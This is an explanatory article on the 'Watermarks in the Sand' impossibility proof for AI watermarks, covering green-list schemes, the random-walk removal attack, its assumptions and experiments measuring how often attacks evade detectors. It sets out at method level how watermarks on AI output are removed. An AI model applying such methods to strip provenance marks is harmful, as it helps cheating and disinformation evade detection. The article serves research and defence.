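# "Watermarks in the Sand": the impossibility result for strong AI watermarking

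## What an AI watermark is and what the paper claims

An AI watermark is a statistical signal that a developer embeds in a model's output while the model generates it. Readers do not notice the signal, but a detector can find it later. Developers and lawmakers want watermarks so that people can tell machine-made text, images and audio from human work, for example to trace disinformation, catch students who hand in chatbot essays, or keep machine-made text out of training data for future models.

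In November 2023, *Watermarks in the Sand* proved that a watermark that would stop a determined attacker cannot exist, given some assumptions about what the attacker can do. Its authors are Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman, Danilo Francati, Daniele Venturi, Giuseppe Ateniese and Boaz Barak, then at Harvard, George Mason University and Sapienza University of Rome. The paper appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna.

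A watermarking scheme is a pair of algorithms. The generation algorithm takes a model and a random key and produces a version of the model whose outputs carry a signal. The detection algorithm takes a piece of content and returns yes or no, depending on whether it detects the signal.

Unlike watermarking, the "AI detectors" sold to schools leave the model unchanged and search finished text for features of style that are common in AI writing and rare in human writing. Nobody can guarantee their error rates, because these features change with each model and some people write that way too. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, note that developers of such detectors measure the error rates only on limited datasets, and that OpenAI withdrew its own detector because of its low accuracy. A watermark avoids the problem of unknown error rates because the developer chooses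 the pattern at random and so knows how often it should appear by chance.

### A green-word example

Suppose a text contains 100 points where two words would work equally well ("big" or "large", "begin" or "start"). A secret key marks one word of each pair "green", as if by a coin toss. Someone who writes without the key will pick the green word about half the time, so unmarked text has about 50 green words. The watermarked model picks green words more often, and its text has 75.

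For 100 fair coin tosses the standard deviation is 5. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what unmarked text would show:

z = (green − 50) / 5

The watermarked text scores 5. The usual threshold is 1.645, which unmarked text exceeds about 5% of the time. Crossing it here takes 59 green words. Unmarked text would contain 75 or more green words by chance about three times in ten million.

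This is a simplified version of a real scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the model picks a token, the scheme hashes the previous token (turns it into a scrambled number), uses that number to seed a random number generator, and splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant to the model's scores for the green tokens, and the model samples as usual. The detector rebuilds the lists from the text and counts the green tokens, so it does not need the model. With half the vocabulary green and T tokens, the score is z = 2(green − T/2)/√T, which for T = 100 is the formula above.

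The bonus affects the model's choice only where several tokens would fit. After "Barack", the model will write "Obama" whatever that token's colour. A text with no free choices, such as a standard line of computer code or a passage the model has memorised, therefore can't carry a watermark. This limit applies to watermarks generally, and it matters for the proof because an attacker needs the same freedom of choice to remove a signal that the developer used to plant it.

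The coin tosses in the toy example are independent, so the exact odds can be calculated. In the real scheme they are not quite independent, because each green list has a fixed size, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the z-test then flags unmarked text more often than its nominal false-positive rate. Repetition can also inflate the z-score. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that names Barack Obama thirty times collects thirty green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair once.

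### Error rates and keys

The false positive rate is the probability, over the random choice of key, that the detector flags a text made without the key. Zhang and colleagues require the bound to hold for every prompt x and every output y:

Pr[Detect_k(x, y) = 1] ≤ ε_pos

The randomness here is in the key k, while the text stays fixed. That is why the guarantee needs no assumption about how people write: a non-native speaker's essay and a legal contract get the same bound. (It also means that an unlucky essay stays unlucky. If it happens to be rich in green words under the key in use, the detector will flag it every time.)

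The acceptable false positive rate depends on how the detector is used. A teacher who checks 1,000 honest essays at a threshold of 1.645 will flag about 50 of them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a stricter threshold of 4, which has a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, so the same teacher would most likely flag none. A stricter threshold also makes the detector miss a larger share of watermarked outputs, which is called the false negative rate. In their test on 200-token passages, the detector caught 98.4% of watermarked texts at the threshold of 4, and most of the misses were texts with little free choice. The lenient threshold is harder for an attacker to beat, since text that scores below 1.645 also scores below 4.

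Schemes also differ in who can run the detector. Anyone can run it under public detection, but a secret-key watermark requires a key that usually only the developer and those it trusts hold. Public detection is more useful to newspapers and social media platforms, but it also lets an attacker edit a text, test it, and edit again until the detector stops flagging it. A secret key denies the attacker that feedback. Zhang and colleagues prove their result for secret keys, the harder case for the attacker, so it covers public detection too. They also favor the defender by letting the detector see the prompt and letting the developer use the model's internal workings to plant the signal.

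### Strong and weak watermarks

Low error rates are not enough. A developer could have the model end every answer with "This text was generated by an AI model". The detector would never miss an untouched answer, and hardly any human text would contain the sentence. But anyone can delete it. (Strictly, the sentence fails the false positive definition as well, since a person can type it and the detector will flag the result under any key.)

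Hiding the mark in the character codes is a subtler version of the same mistake. In *Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (2023), Sato, Takezawa and colleagues replace ordinary spaces with a different space character that looks the same on screen. Detection is almost perfect, but one find-and-replace removes the mark. They acknowledge this and defend the method on the grounds that most students have never heard of Unicode.

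So a definition of security has to say which attacks the watermark must survive. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two levels:

- A weak watermark comes with a promise to survive a stated set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. At the very least it must survive copying and pasting.
- A strong watermark is one that no attacker with limited computing power can remove without clearly lowering the output's quality. The attacker may make any changes at all.

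The green-word text makes a decent weak watermark. Suppose the watermark is only guaranteed to survive changes to at most 10 of the 100 choices. Even if all ten edits turn a green word red, 65 green words remain and z is 3, well above 1.645. Kirchenbauer and colleagues do the same calculation for their scheme, where each edit can turn two tokens red because a token also sets the list for the next one. An attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 of 1,000 tokens can create at most 400 red ones, which leaves z at about 6.3. They estimate that removing the watermark from a long text requires editing roughly a quarter of it. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) uses one fixed green list for the whole text and proves that this doubles the number of edits the watermark can survive.

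Weak watermarks are useful, and the theorem does not rule them out. They can help filter AI text out of a training set, for example, because the people who posted the text mostly do not care whether the filter catches it. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues make the broader point that most users will never try to remove a watermark. But a student who wants to pass off an AI-written essay as their own, or a propagandist who wants to pass off an AI-written news report as genuine, will try, and having to change many words will not in itself stop them.

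### The claim

"Watermarks in the Sand" proves that, under certain conditions, an attacker can defeat any watermarking scheme with a low false positive rate. Given a prompt and the watermarked answer to it, the attacker can, in a feasible amount of time, turn the answer into another one that is at least as good and that the detector will probably not flag. The attacker does not need the key or need to know which scheme the developer used. Roughly, the attacker must be able to judge how good an answer is, and to make small random changes that often enough leave it as good and that, when repeated, thoroughly explore the possible good answers. The attacker can be much weaker than the model under attack. The authors also ran a version of the attack against existing watermarks for text and images.

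Most of the weight in this claim rests on "at least as good". Earlier work on removal mostly assumed that the attacker wants to keep the answer and lose the mark, which makes the attacker a paraphraser. Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption. A student with a watermarked essay does not need a rewording of it, only "another essay that would get the same grade". They therefore define quality as a score Q(x, y) between 0 and 1 for how well output y answers prompt x. It does not measure similarity to the original output. The attack succeeds if the new output y′ satisfies

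Detect_k(x, y′) = 0 and Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y)

In *Watermarking in the Sand*, their plain-language account of the work, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) describe the attacker's goal the same way, as using the watermarked output to find a different output that answers the prompt equally well.

For the green-word text, the two definitions are nearly equivalent, because swapping "big" for "large" changes neither the quality nor the meaning. They differ when the content carries the watermark. Suppose the prompt asks for a short story and the model uses the key to choose the heroine's name, her town and the colour of her coat. A paraphraser who keeps these details also keeps the watermark, however many sentences change. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason for their definition in an appendix to the conference version of the paper. They note that the theorem would not hold in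 general if the attacker had to preserve meaning. If the prompt had specified the heroine's name, the attacker would have to keep it, but the name could not carry the watermark because the model did not choose it.

The paper's other reason is that attackers care about quality. Someone who asks for a fake *New York Times* story reporting that some event happened needs the story to be convincing, but it doesn't matter to them whether the invented eyewitness is a baker or a bus driver.

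An obvious objection is that some attackers need to keep the original meaning. A later revision of *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) points out that the attack maintains only quality, so it can change the content. The reply in *Watermarks in the Sand* works for any requirement the attacker could have written into the prompt. But the theorem gives no assurance to someone who reads the output and wants to keep a particular plot twist or argument, since that may be where the signal is. The definition still seems right for cheating and disinformation, the cases that made people want strong watermarks, because neither a cheat who wants a grade nor a propagandist who wants to be believed is attached to a particular draft.

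### Earlier impossibility results

The paper was not the first to prove that detection has limits. Sadasivan and colleagues had shown in March 2023 that any detector gets worse as AI text comes to resemble human text. Their measure of the gap is the total variation distance TV, which is 0 when the two distributions of text are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Their measure of the detector is AUROC, for which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The bound is

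AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

so at a distance of 0.1 no detector can score above 0.595. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), reports the main reply, which is that small differences add up: given a longer text or several samples from the same source, the distance climbs towards 1 and detection becomes possible again. In any case the bound mainly threatens detectors that rely on style. A developer who watermarks the output creates a gap on purpose, one that is visible to whoever has the key, and better imitation of human writing does not close it.

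In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that a watermark can be removed if it changes an image's pixel values only slightly. Their attack adds random noise to a representation of the picture and then uses a generative model to clean it up. With enough noise, no detector can reliably find the watermark, including detectors that haven't been invented yet. The proof does not cover watermarks that alter what the picture shows. One of these, Tree-Ring, withstood the attack in their tests, and they recommended that developers move toward this kind of watermark.

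A month before *Watermarks in the Sand*, Sato and colleagues proved that a universal eraser exists for text. It replaces the watermarked text with the nearest text that the unmarked model could have produced. The result is more a proof of existence than a practical method, because the eraser needs to know the unmarked model's outputs and has unlimited time to search them. The proof also assumes that the watermark barely changes the meaning, and Sato and colleagues thought defenders could avoid the result by breaking this assumption. Good translations or summaries of a text all resemble each other, but an essay prompt has many different good answers, and a watermark could work by choosing among them.

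They supported this with a small counterexample. The unmarked model gives a different answer to each of two prompts, and each answer is useless for the other prompt. The watermarked model gives a third answer to both prompts, and it suits both. An eraser that receives only the third answer cannot determine which unmarked answer should replace it. The attacker in *Watermarks in the Sand* also has the prompt, so in this example the attacker can pick the unmarked answer that fits.

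## The proof, its assumptions and related theory

The proof starts from the false positive rate. For any fixed answer, the detector may flag it under at most a fraction ε_pos of keys. Averaged over keys, it therefore flags at most that fraction of all good answers to a prompt. If the rate is 1%, someone who picks a good answer at random, without the key, gets an unflagged one at least 99% of the time. The attacker can't write good answers from scratch (otherwise they wouldn't need the watermarked model), but they already have one from the model. The attack changes it in small steps until it becomes a random good answer.

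### The random-walk attack

Zhang and colleagues give the attacker two tools. A quality oracle is any means of scoring an answer, such as a language model that grades it. A perturbation oracle is any means of making a random change, such as deleting a few words and letting a small model fill the gap. The change must leave the answer at least as good with some minimum probability ε_pert, which may be low but not zero. The attack runs as follows:

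1. Score the watermarked answer and call the score q₀.
2. Make a random change and score the result.
3. Keep the change if the new score is at least q₀. Otherwise undo it.
4. Do this t times and output the final text, or give up if too few changes passed.

The proof represents every possible answer that scores at least q₀ as a point on a graph. An arrow runs from one answer to another if a single change can turn the first into the second, and the arrow's weight is the probability of that change. Because the attacker undoes any change that lowers the score below q₀, the walk never leaves these points, and the final text is at least as good as the original. The rest of the proof must show that the detector will probably not flag this text.

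This requires the graph to be irreducible, meaning that a path leads from every point to every other, and aperiodic, meaning that the walk has no fixed cycle. If each step had to swap one word of the green-word text for its partner, the number of green words would alternate between odd and even. After 1,000 steps, one could still tell whether the original number was odd. Allowing a step to sometimes leave the text unchanged breaks the cycle.

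If both conditions hold, a standard theorem about random walks applies. The probability of being at each point settles down to one fixed distribution, the stationary distribution, wherever the walk began. The mixing time is the number of steps until the remaining difference is below a chosen error ε_dist. The stationary distribution depends on the perturbation oracle and the floor q₀, and the attacker chose the oracle without knowing the key. So the final text is in the same position as a text that somebody wrote without the key, and the detector flags it with probability of about ε_pos at most. (The floor q₀ does come from the watermarked answer, so in principle it could carry some information about the key. The proof treats it as independent, which seems harmless if quality is anything like a school grade.)

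### What the theorems promise

Theorem 2 of the paper shows that the attacker's chance of success is about (1 − ε_pos)/2, where ε_pos is the false positive rate. If that rate is 1/10, the chance is about 9/20. The number of changes the attacker has to try is proportional to the longest mixing time divided by ε_pert, the probability that a change passes. If one change in ten passes, each step of the walk takes about ten tries.

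That is well short of the "probability close to one" in the paper's informal statement of the result. The factor of one half comes from how much Theorem 2 assumes. It requires the graph to be irreducible and aperiodic only for quality floors at or above the median quality of the model's watermarked answers. Half the time the attacker starts from an answer below the median, and then the theorem promises nothing. Theorem 6, in the appendix, replaces the median with any percentile v:

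success = (1 − v/100) × (1 − ε_pos) × (1 − ε_dist) × Pr[enough changes pass]

With v at the 5th percentile, 1% false positives and a 1% mixing error, the first three factors multiply to 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.93. Extra tries bring the last factor close to 1. For example, if the walk needs 1,000 accepted steps and half of all changes pass, 2,200 tries will almost certainly be enough. An attacker without the key can't be guaranteed a success probability above 1 − ε_pos, here 0.99, because the detector may flag the remaining 1% whatever the attacker does.

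The better figure requires the graph to meet the conditions at more quality levels. This is probably only a slightly stronger assumption, because a lower floor allows more intermediate texts, which should make it easier to get from one answer to another, and Theorem 2 already includes the highest floors.

### How long the walk takes

The paper bounds the mixing time by

t ≤ O( 1/(1 − g) × log( 1/(π_min × ε_dist) ) )

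Here π_min is the probability of the least likely answer under the stationary distribution, and g is the second-largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) of the matrix of step probabilities. The spectral gap, 1 − g, is small when the graph has bottlenecks, for example when two large clusters of answers have only a few paths between them.

The logarithm stays fairly small even when the number of possible texts is enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰⁰ texts of 200 tokens. Even if all of them were good answers and equally likely, the logarithm would be only about 2,170 for a mixing error of 1%. The bound therefore depends mainly on the spectral gap. At a gap of 1/100 it is around 200,000 steps, constants aside, and at a gap of one in a billion the attack is impractical. Nobody knows the gap for real text, because the matrix has a row for every possible answer. The theorem assumes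 fast mixing rather than proving it. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025), a critical reply from the University of California, Los Angeles, adds that an attacker who can't estimate the gap does not know when to stop.

For the green-word text, suppose each step picks one of the 100 choices at random and tosses a coin to decide which of the two words to use. Both words are equally good, so every change passes the quality check, and the gap is exactly 1/100. Once the walk has picked every choice at least once, the text is independent of the original. This takes about 519 steps on average.

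The watermark disappears much sooner. After n steps, an expected share of 0.99ⁿ of the choices is still untouched, and only those carry the signal:

expected z = 5 × 0.99ⁿ

This falls below 1.645 after 111 steps, when about a third of the choices are untouched. It falls below the stricter threshold of 4 after 23 steps. These are averages, so at step 111 the detector still flags roughly half of the attacked texts. By step 200 it flags about 15%, compared with about 5% of unmarked texts.

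Full mixing is therefore sufficient for removal but not necessary. Harel-Canada and colleagues report that attacked texts remained traceable to their originals in every test. This is evidence against the mixing assumption, as they argue, but it doesn't show that the watermark survived. Anyone could also trace a green-word text with a third of its choices untouched, and that text has a good chance of evading the detector.

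### Whether judging is easier than writing

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model able to write good answers should also be able to recognise them. If so, the attacker can use the watermarked model to grade answers.

Harel-Canada and colleagues doubt that this holds for language models. Models are trained to continue text plausibly, and most of their training text is polished. It rarely includes drafts with margin notes about faults, such as a plot point that contradicts chapter 3. Models may therefore judge writing by surface features, for example by mistaking complex syntax for professionalism. The best automated judge they tested, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms) of 77%.

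This objection should weaken as models improve, since nothing in the theorem limits how good the judge can be. Small errors do matter in a long walk, though. A judge that lets through one damaging change per hundred steps leaves about two flaws in the text after 200 steps. Theorem 2 assumes a perfect judge, but the definition of a successful attack can be relaxed to allow a small loss of quality γ:

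Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y) − γ

A student who would settle for a slightly lower grade can live with a slightly unreliable judge.

### Whether small changes connect the good answers

Some prompts have only one right answer, such as a set of linear equations with a prescribed format for the solution. Any change to that answer lowers its quality, so the attack can't start. But the answer can't carry a watermark either, because there is no other acceptable way to write it.

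Zhang and colleagues generalise from this case. They expect the attack to be feasible wherever watermarking is, because a developer needs a large set of good answers from which the key can select a few. The attacker needs less than the developer in one respect, since the attack can succeed even if most of its changes fail. Good answers that the model would almost never write could leave the graph disconnected, so Zhang and colleagues weight each answer by its probability under the model.

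The generalisation has a gap, however, because the developer needs many good answers, while the attacker also needs small changes to link them. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a story prompt to which *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers. Turning one into the other by small edits would produce muddled blends along the way, which a strict quality floor would reject. The good answers may therefore fall into separate groups that small, quality-preserving edits cannot connect.

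An attacker only needs to reach an unflagged story, not turn *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings*. If the watermark is in the wording, many versions of *Star Wars* are unflagged. The objection is more serious when the key chooses the plot. Suppose a developer lists 100 plots for a prompt and lets the key pick one, and the detector flags every story with that plot. Any given story has one plot, so the false positive rate is 1%, and no series of small edits that keeps the story coherent will remove the mark. The scheme is crude, since everyone who enters the prompt gets the same plot, but it meets the definition of a watermark and fails the theorem's connectedness condition.

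Harel-Canada and colleagues concede that the islands might connect if the attacker can temporarily lower the quality or make larger edits. The theorem allows larger edits, because a perturbation oracle can be any random procedure. The main question is then whether a model too weak to write the story could give it a different plot without making it worse, which seems much harder than replacing a phrase.

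### Attackers weaker than the model

An attacker who can write equally good answers alone does not need the random walk, since they can defeat any watermark by writing a fresh answer. The theorem is interesting because its attacker needs only a small open model to make the changes and ordinary user access to the watermarked model.

The theorem therefore matters most for the best models. If an unwatermarked model of comparable ability is available, people who want unmarked text will use it, however robust the watermark is. If the best unwatermarked model is slightly worse, it can still serve as a good perturbation oracle because it can rewrite whole paragraphs at a time.

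Zhang and colleagues expect progress in AI to favour the attacker, and they illustrate this with a thought experiment based on a 1985 result in complexity theory by Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani. Suppose a prompt has N good answers. The attacker adds the condition that a hash of the answer (here a 256-bit number computed from the text) must be smaller than 2²⁵⁶/N. Each good answer meets the condition with probability 1/N, so on average one does, and about 37% of the time exactly one does. When exactly one does, the model can't plant a signal by choosing among good answers. The attacker can find N by trial and error, and can vary the hash and try again.

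In November 2023, "Watermarks in the Sand" cautioned that models could not evaluate even simple hash functions and got worse as conditions piled up. Models can now compute any hash exactly by running code, and they follow long lists of conditions far better. The remaining obstacle is search. With a cryptographic hash, a model can only generate candidates until one fits, which takes about N attempts for a text with N possible versions, and even the green-word text has 2¹⁰⁰. A simple rule that the model can follow as it writes avoids the search. For the green-word text, the attacker could toss 100 coins and dictate which word of each pair to use. Real essays don't come with a list of their free choices, so the attacker would have to find rules that cover most of them.

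### Watermarks against limited attackers

Cryptographers have responded by proving security against attackers with stated limits. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility result and cite it as their reason for taking this approach in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*. Their main tool is the pseudorandom code, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced in 2024. Like any error-correcting code, it can be decoded after some of its symbols have changed, but its codewords look random to anyone without the key. The developer uses a codeword in place of the random numbers that help select the model's words. No one without the key can then feasibly tell marked output from unmarked, so the watermark does not noticeably lower quality.

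Christ and Gunn's construction relies on secret parity checks, which are small sets of positions where the bits of a codeword usually add up to an even number. A random string passes about half of the checks, and a codeword passes more than half. Each check involves few bits, so enough of them still pass after an attacker flips some of the codeword's bits. Small checks are also easier to find by brute force. One image watermark uses checks of only three positions, so an attacker can try every combination.

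The 2025 codes avoid this weakness. They survive a fixed share of substitutions, insertions and deletions even if the attacker has the detection key and unlimited computing power, so a developer could let anyone run the detector without making the watermark easier to remove. The proof relies on a new conjecture, and the guaranteed share of edits is small. For text, this share scales roughly with the seventh power of the randomness per token, so halving the randomness cuts the share to about 1/128 of its previous value.

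*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how robust this approach can be. Three of its five authors (Francati, Venturi and Ateniese) also co-wrote "Watermarks in the Sand". If each symbol has q possible values, no such watermark can reliably survive independent random changes to more than a share 1 − 1/q of the symbols. For bits, the limit is one half. The attacker in the proof replaces every symbol with a random one. About 1/q of the symbols stay the same by chance, and the result is a purely random string. A detector that still flagged it would also flag other random strings, so its false positive rate would be too high. This is the random-walk argument done in a single step, and it needs no quality oracle because it makes no claim about quality. The limit is exact, since the paper also constructs a code that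 works at any lower rate of changes.

If each token could take any of 50,000 values, an attacker would have to change nearly every token to reach the limit, but text rarely leaves that much choice. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, consider text in which each token is one of two equally likely words. An attacker who may change 100 of 200 tokens can reach about half of all possible texts, so either at least one of those texts is unflagged or the detector flags about half of all texts. The paper also constructs a watermark that comes close to this limit, surviving random substitutions of just under half of the tokens, even if only a fixed share of tokens offer one bit of choice. Earlier schemes of this kind needed more choice per token as the vocabulary grew.

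Two other theory papers from 2026 continue this line of research and do not overturn the impossibility result. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* develops codes for insertions and deletions over small alphabets, and calls the existing theory for such edits "far from satisfactory". *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* studies image watermarks and attackers who can query the detector in batches.

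Francati and colleagues also attacked an existing image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song. It hides a codeword in the plus and minus signs of the 16,384 random numbers from which the image generator Stable Diffusion starts. The detector runs the generator approximately backwards and reads off the signs. The watermark survived noise, blur and colour changes, which flipped at most 26% of the signs, and heavy compression, which flipped about a third. The researchers then cropped 15 pixels from each edge of 512 × 512 images and stretched them back to full size. The images looked the same, but about half of the signs flipped, and detection failed in all of the more than 1,000 cases.

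The match with the theoretical limit is suggestive, but the researchers point out that cropping is not the independent random corruption the theorem assumes. Cropping shifts the whole grid, so it may displace much of the codeword without destroying it. A detector that tried a range of crops and scales might recover the codeword, but the experiment did not include this defence.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can modify it and delete the code that adds a watermark, so the signal has to be in the model's weights. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) add a small random number to the model's score for each token in the vocabulary. The detector adds up those numbers for the distinct tokens in a text, and about 300 tokens are enough for detection. They prove that removing the watermark requires a much larger change to the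 scores than adding it did, by a factor of nearly √n for a vocabulary of n tokens, and that such a large change ruins the model.

The proof assumes that the attacker's best guess at the original model is the watermarked model itself, with normally distributed errors around it. For detection from text, it also assumes that the attacker alters only the last-layer scores. An attacker with good training text knows more than this and can also retrain the other layers. *OpenStamp* (2026) tested several open-weight watermarks, including one labelled "Unremovable", by fine-tuning a watermarked Llama-2-7B on ordinary web text. All of them became harder to detect.

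## Experiments on removing watermarks

Two teams have tried the random-walk attack on existing text watermarks. Zhang and colleagues reported that it defeated all three schemes they attacked, with little loss of quality. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that it failed about nine times out of ten. The two teams counted success very differently, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

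### The original test

In 2023 and 2024, Zhang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, continue news articles, usually for 200 tokens. They used three watermarks. KGW is the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, Unigram is the variant with one fixed green list, and EXP steers the model's random choices without changing the overall distribution of text.

T5-XL, an older and weaker model, made the changes by filling in gaps of six words at a time. A reward model (a small model trained to predict which answer people prefer) compared each candidate with the original. In most runs, GPT-3.5 then checked the text for errors such as repetition or stray capitals. GPT-4 graded the results but took no part in the attack.

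| Scheme | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | GPT-4 quality score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KGW | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.088 |
| Unigram | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.081 |
| EXP | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.068 |

All three averages ended below the lenient threshold of 1.645. In 12 KGW texts examined more closely, the z-score fell steadily during the walk while GPT-4's rating stayed near zero.

To score quality, GPT-4 compared each attacked text with its original. A comparison counted as +1 if GPT-4 strongly preferred the attacked text, −1 if it strongly preferred the original, and 0 otherwise, so the score doesn't capture slight losses in quality. The average of −0.088 for KGW means that strong preferences for the original outnumbered strong preferences for the attacked text by about 9 in every 100 comparisons. The averages cover only the texts on which the attack succeeded.

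One of the published examples is an essay on whether beginners are more likely than experts to make important contributions. After the attack, the essay opens with the claim that "the beginner is king" and goes on to a "scholarly statement" that sparks "a heated scholarly debate". It is still fluent and on topic, but a teacher would probably give it a lower grade.

As a control, the researchers had T5-XL write 40 continuations without help, and GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version every time. So the walk produced text far better than its editor could write. The choice of judge is a weaker point, because GPT-3.5 was a stronger model than Llama-2-7B. It only judged the text, but it could probably have written the articles itself, in which case the attacker didn't need the watermarked model.

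The attack also had advantages that a real attacker might lack. The researchers scored the intermediate texts with the detector and could stop a run once the z-score dropped below 1.645, which an attacker without the key can't do. They suggest that such an attacker stop after replacing a fixed share of the words, such as 70% in a text of about 500 tokens. They also discarded starting texts that were badly repetitive, since T5-XL tends to continue the repetition.

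"Watermarks in the Sand" also reports tests of the attack on images, against two watermarks for Stable Diffusion models. Each step repainted a small random square, and the attack ran for 100 accepted steps. The average p-value, the probability that an unmarked image would score at least as high, rose from about 0.00002 to 0.206 for Invisible Watermark and from about 0.000006 to 0.059 for Stable Signature. GPT-4's quality scores were −0.138 and −0.088, respectively. The researchers call these results preliminary because the repainting model was not much weaker than the models under attack. The Stable Signature result is also marginal because, with an average of 0.059, many of the images probably still had p-values below 0.05.

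### A larger test with human reviewers

Harel-Canada and colleagues presented "Sandcastles in the Storm" at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a much stronger model, to write 270 watermarked stories, essays and news articles of roughly 500 to 700 words. The prompts ranged from "Write a 500-word story" to a full plot summary. The researchers tested KGW and two newer schemes, SIR and Adaptive. SIR chooses its favoured tokens based on the meaning of the preceding text, so rewording disturbs them less. Adaptive also uses meaning, but adds no watermark where the model has little choice of token.

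They changed the text in seven ways. Two replaced single words, one refilled six-token gaps with T5-XL as in the original test, one rewrote a sentence at a time, and three reworked the whole document. The walks ranged from 100 steps for document-level changes to 1,000 steps for word-level changes.

#### Tracing texts to their origin

The team tested for mixing indirectly. They took two answers to the same prompt, ran the walk from one of them, and asked a language model which of the two the altered text came from. If the walk had fully mixed, the model could only have guessed. Llama-3.1-70B identified the correct source in all but 53 of 4,555 tests. GPT-4o identified it in 49 of those, and o3-mini in the last four. In a harder version, with 500 sentence rewrites and very similar starting texts, o3-mini identified the correct source in all 54 tests.

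These walks clearly do not mix within these step limits, but a text that can be traced to its original can still have lost its watermark. In one of the hardest cases, GPT-4o could no longer trace an essay on space exploration after 108 sentence rewrites, though the researchers think any human would recognise it from a passage about NASA's Artemis programme. A green-list watermark is in the choice of words, and an essay can lose most of its original wording while keeping its facts about Artemis.

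The removal results from the same paper support this. Every text was still traceable after sentence rewriting, yet the detector missed more than half of the attacked texts in two of the three schemes. Some of the editing methods are also designed to preserve meaning, so they could hardly have hidden a text's origin no matter how long they ran.

#### How well AI judges agree with people

To measure how reliable AI judges are, Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human comparisons between original texts and versions with up to 20 changes. The annotators, several of whom were co-authors, did not know which text was which. They preferred the original 441 times, called a tie 341 times and preferred the altered text 13 times.

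The AI judges had to predict whether people would find the altered text at least as good as the original. Llama-3.1-70B, the watermarked model, reached F1 scores between 37% and 71% depending on how the researchers phrased the question, and 77% after fine-tuning on human verdicts. The best judge was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, at 77.4%. One reward model scored 94 out of 100 on a standard benchmark but only 26% on this task.

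GPT-4o was too expensive for long walks, so the attacks used InternLM as the judge, a reward model with an F1 score of 69.8%. People disagreed with about a third of its approvals in the benchmark. It was still a sensible choice, because in a trial with 150 sentence rewrites, people found the quality intact in 48% of the texts produced with InternLM, against 40% for a fine-tuned Llama judge with a better F1 score.

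Judging code may be even harder. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that checking a program means observing how it behaves when it runs, which is difficult and resource-intensive even with a correct version to compare against. That seems right for large programs with vague specifications, but a student whose homework only has to pass a set of tests can easily judge the code by running them.

#### Removal rates

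Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a text as unmarked if its final detection score was less than two standard deviations above the average for unwatermarked texts. By this measure, the attack succeeded in 26.1% of cases, averaged over the 21 combinations of scheme and editing method. Ten volunteers then compared up to 20 of the successful texts per combination with their originals. The average success rate fell to 10.5% when only texts they judged at least as good as the originals were counted.

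The averages hide a wide spread. Replacing single words never removed the Adaptive watermark, and several other combinations were close to zero. These are the best results for each scheme after human review:

| Scheme | Best editing method | Evaded the detector | Evaded it and kept quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIR | Sentence rewriting | 74.7% | 48.6% |
| KGW | Six-token gaps | 32.4% | 22.7% |
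| Adaptive | Document paraphrasing | 45.2% | 18.1% |

The paper may have swapped the labels SIR and KGW. Its removal results give average starting scores of 5.32 for the SIR texts and 0.28 for the KGW texts, but its dataset summary gives the reverse. KGW's detector reports z-scores, and 5.32 looks like one, so the 48.6% figure probably belongs to KGW.

The 10.5% average over all seven methods understates the threat, because an attacker would not use a method that never works. An attacker may not know which scheme was used, and so may be unable to choose the best method for it. But someone who always rewrote sentences would have succeeded, after human review, about 25% of the time across the three schemes. That is still far below the near-certain success in the theorem's informal statement.

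The reviewed figures are also rough. The 48.6% rests on 13 approvals out of 20 texts, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 63%. The volunteers mostly had technical backgrounds and no special training in language. Readers asked which of two texts is better will also not always call a tie between different essays of equal quality, and whenever a reader prefers the original, the attack counts as a failure. Some of the "degraded" texts may therefore have been about as good as the originals.

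### Why the two tests disagree

Zhang and colleagues attacked KGW by refilling six-token gaps with T5-XL, which lowered the average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6. Harel-Canada and colleagues later attacked KGW the same way. If the texts that started at 5.3 are the KGW ones, their result was similar, with the average falling from 5.3 to 1.6. Zhang and colleagues compared the average with 1.645 and reported success. Harel-Canada and colleagues checked each text separately against a cut-off of 1.27, which 37% of the texts passed.

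Both thresholds make it hard for an attack to count as a success. The threshold in the later test flags about 2 unmarked texts in 100, far more than the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use. For the texts that started at 5.3, the average final score ranged from 0.5 to 3.3 across the seven editing methods. A school that used the threshold of 4 to avoid accusing honest students would therefore have missed the typical attacked text, whichever method the attacker used.

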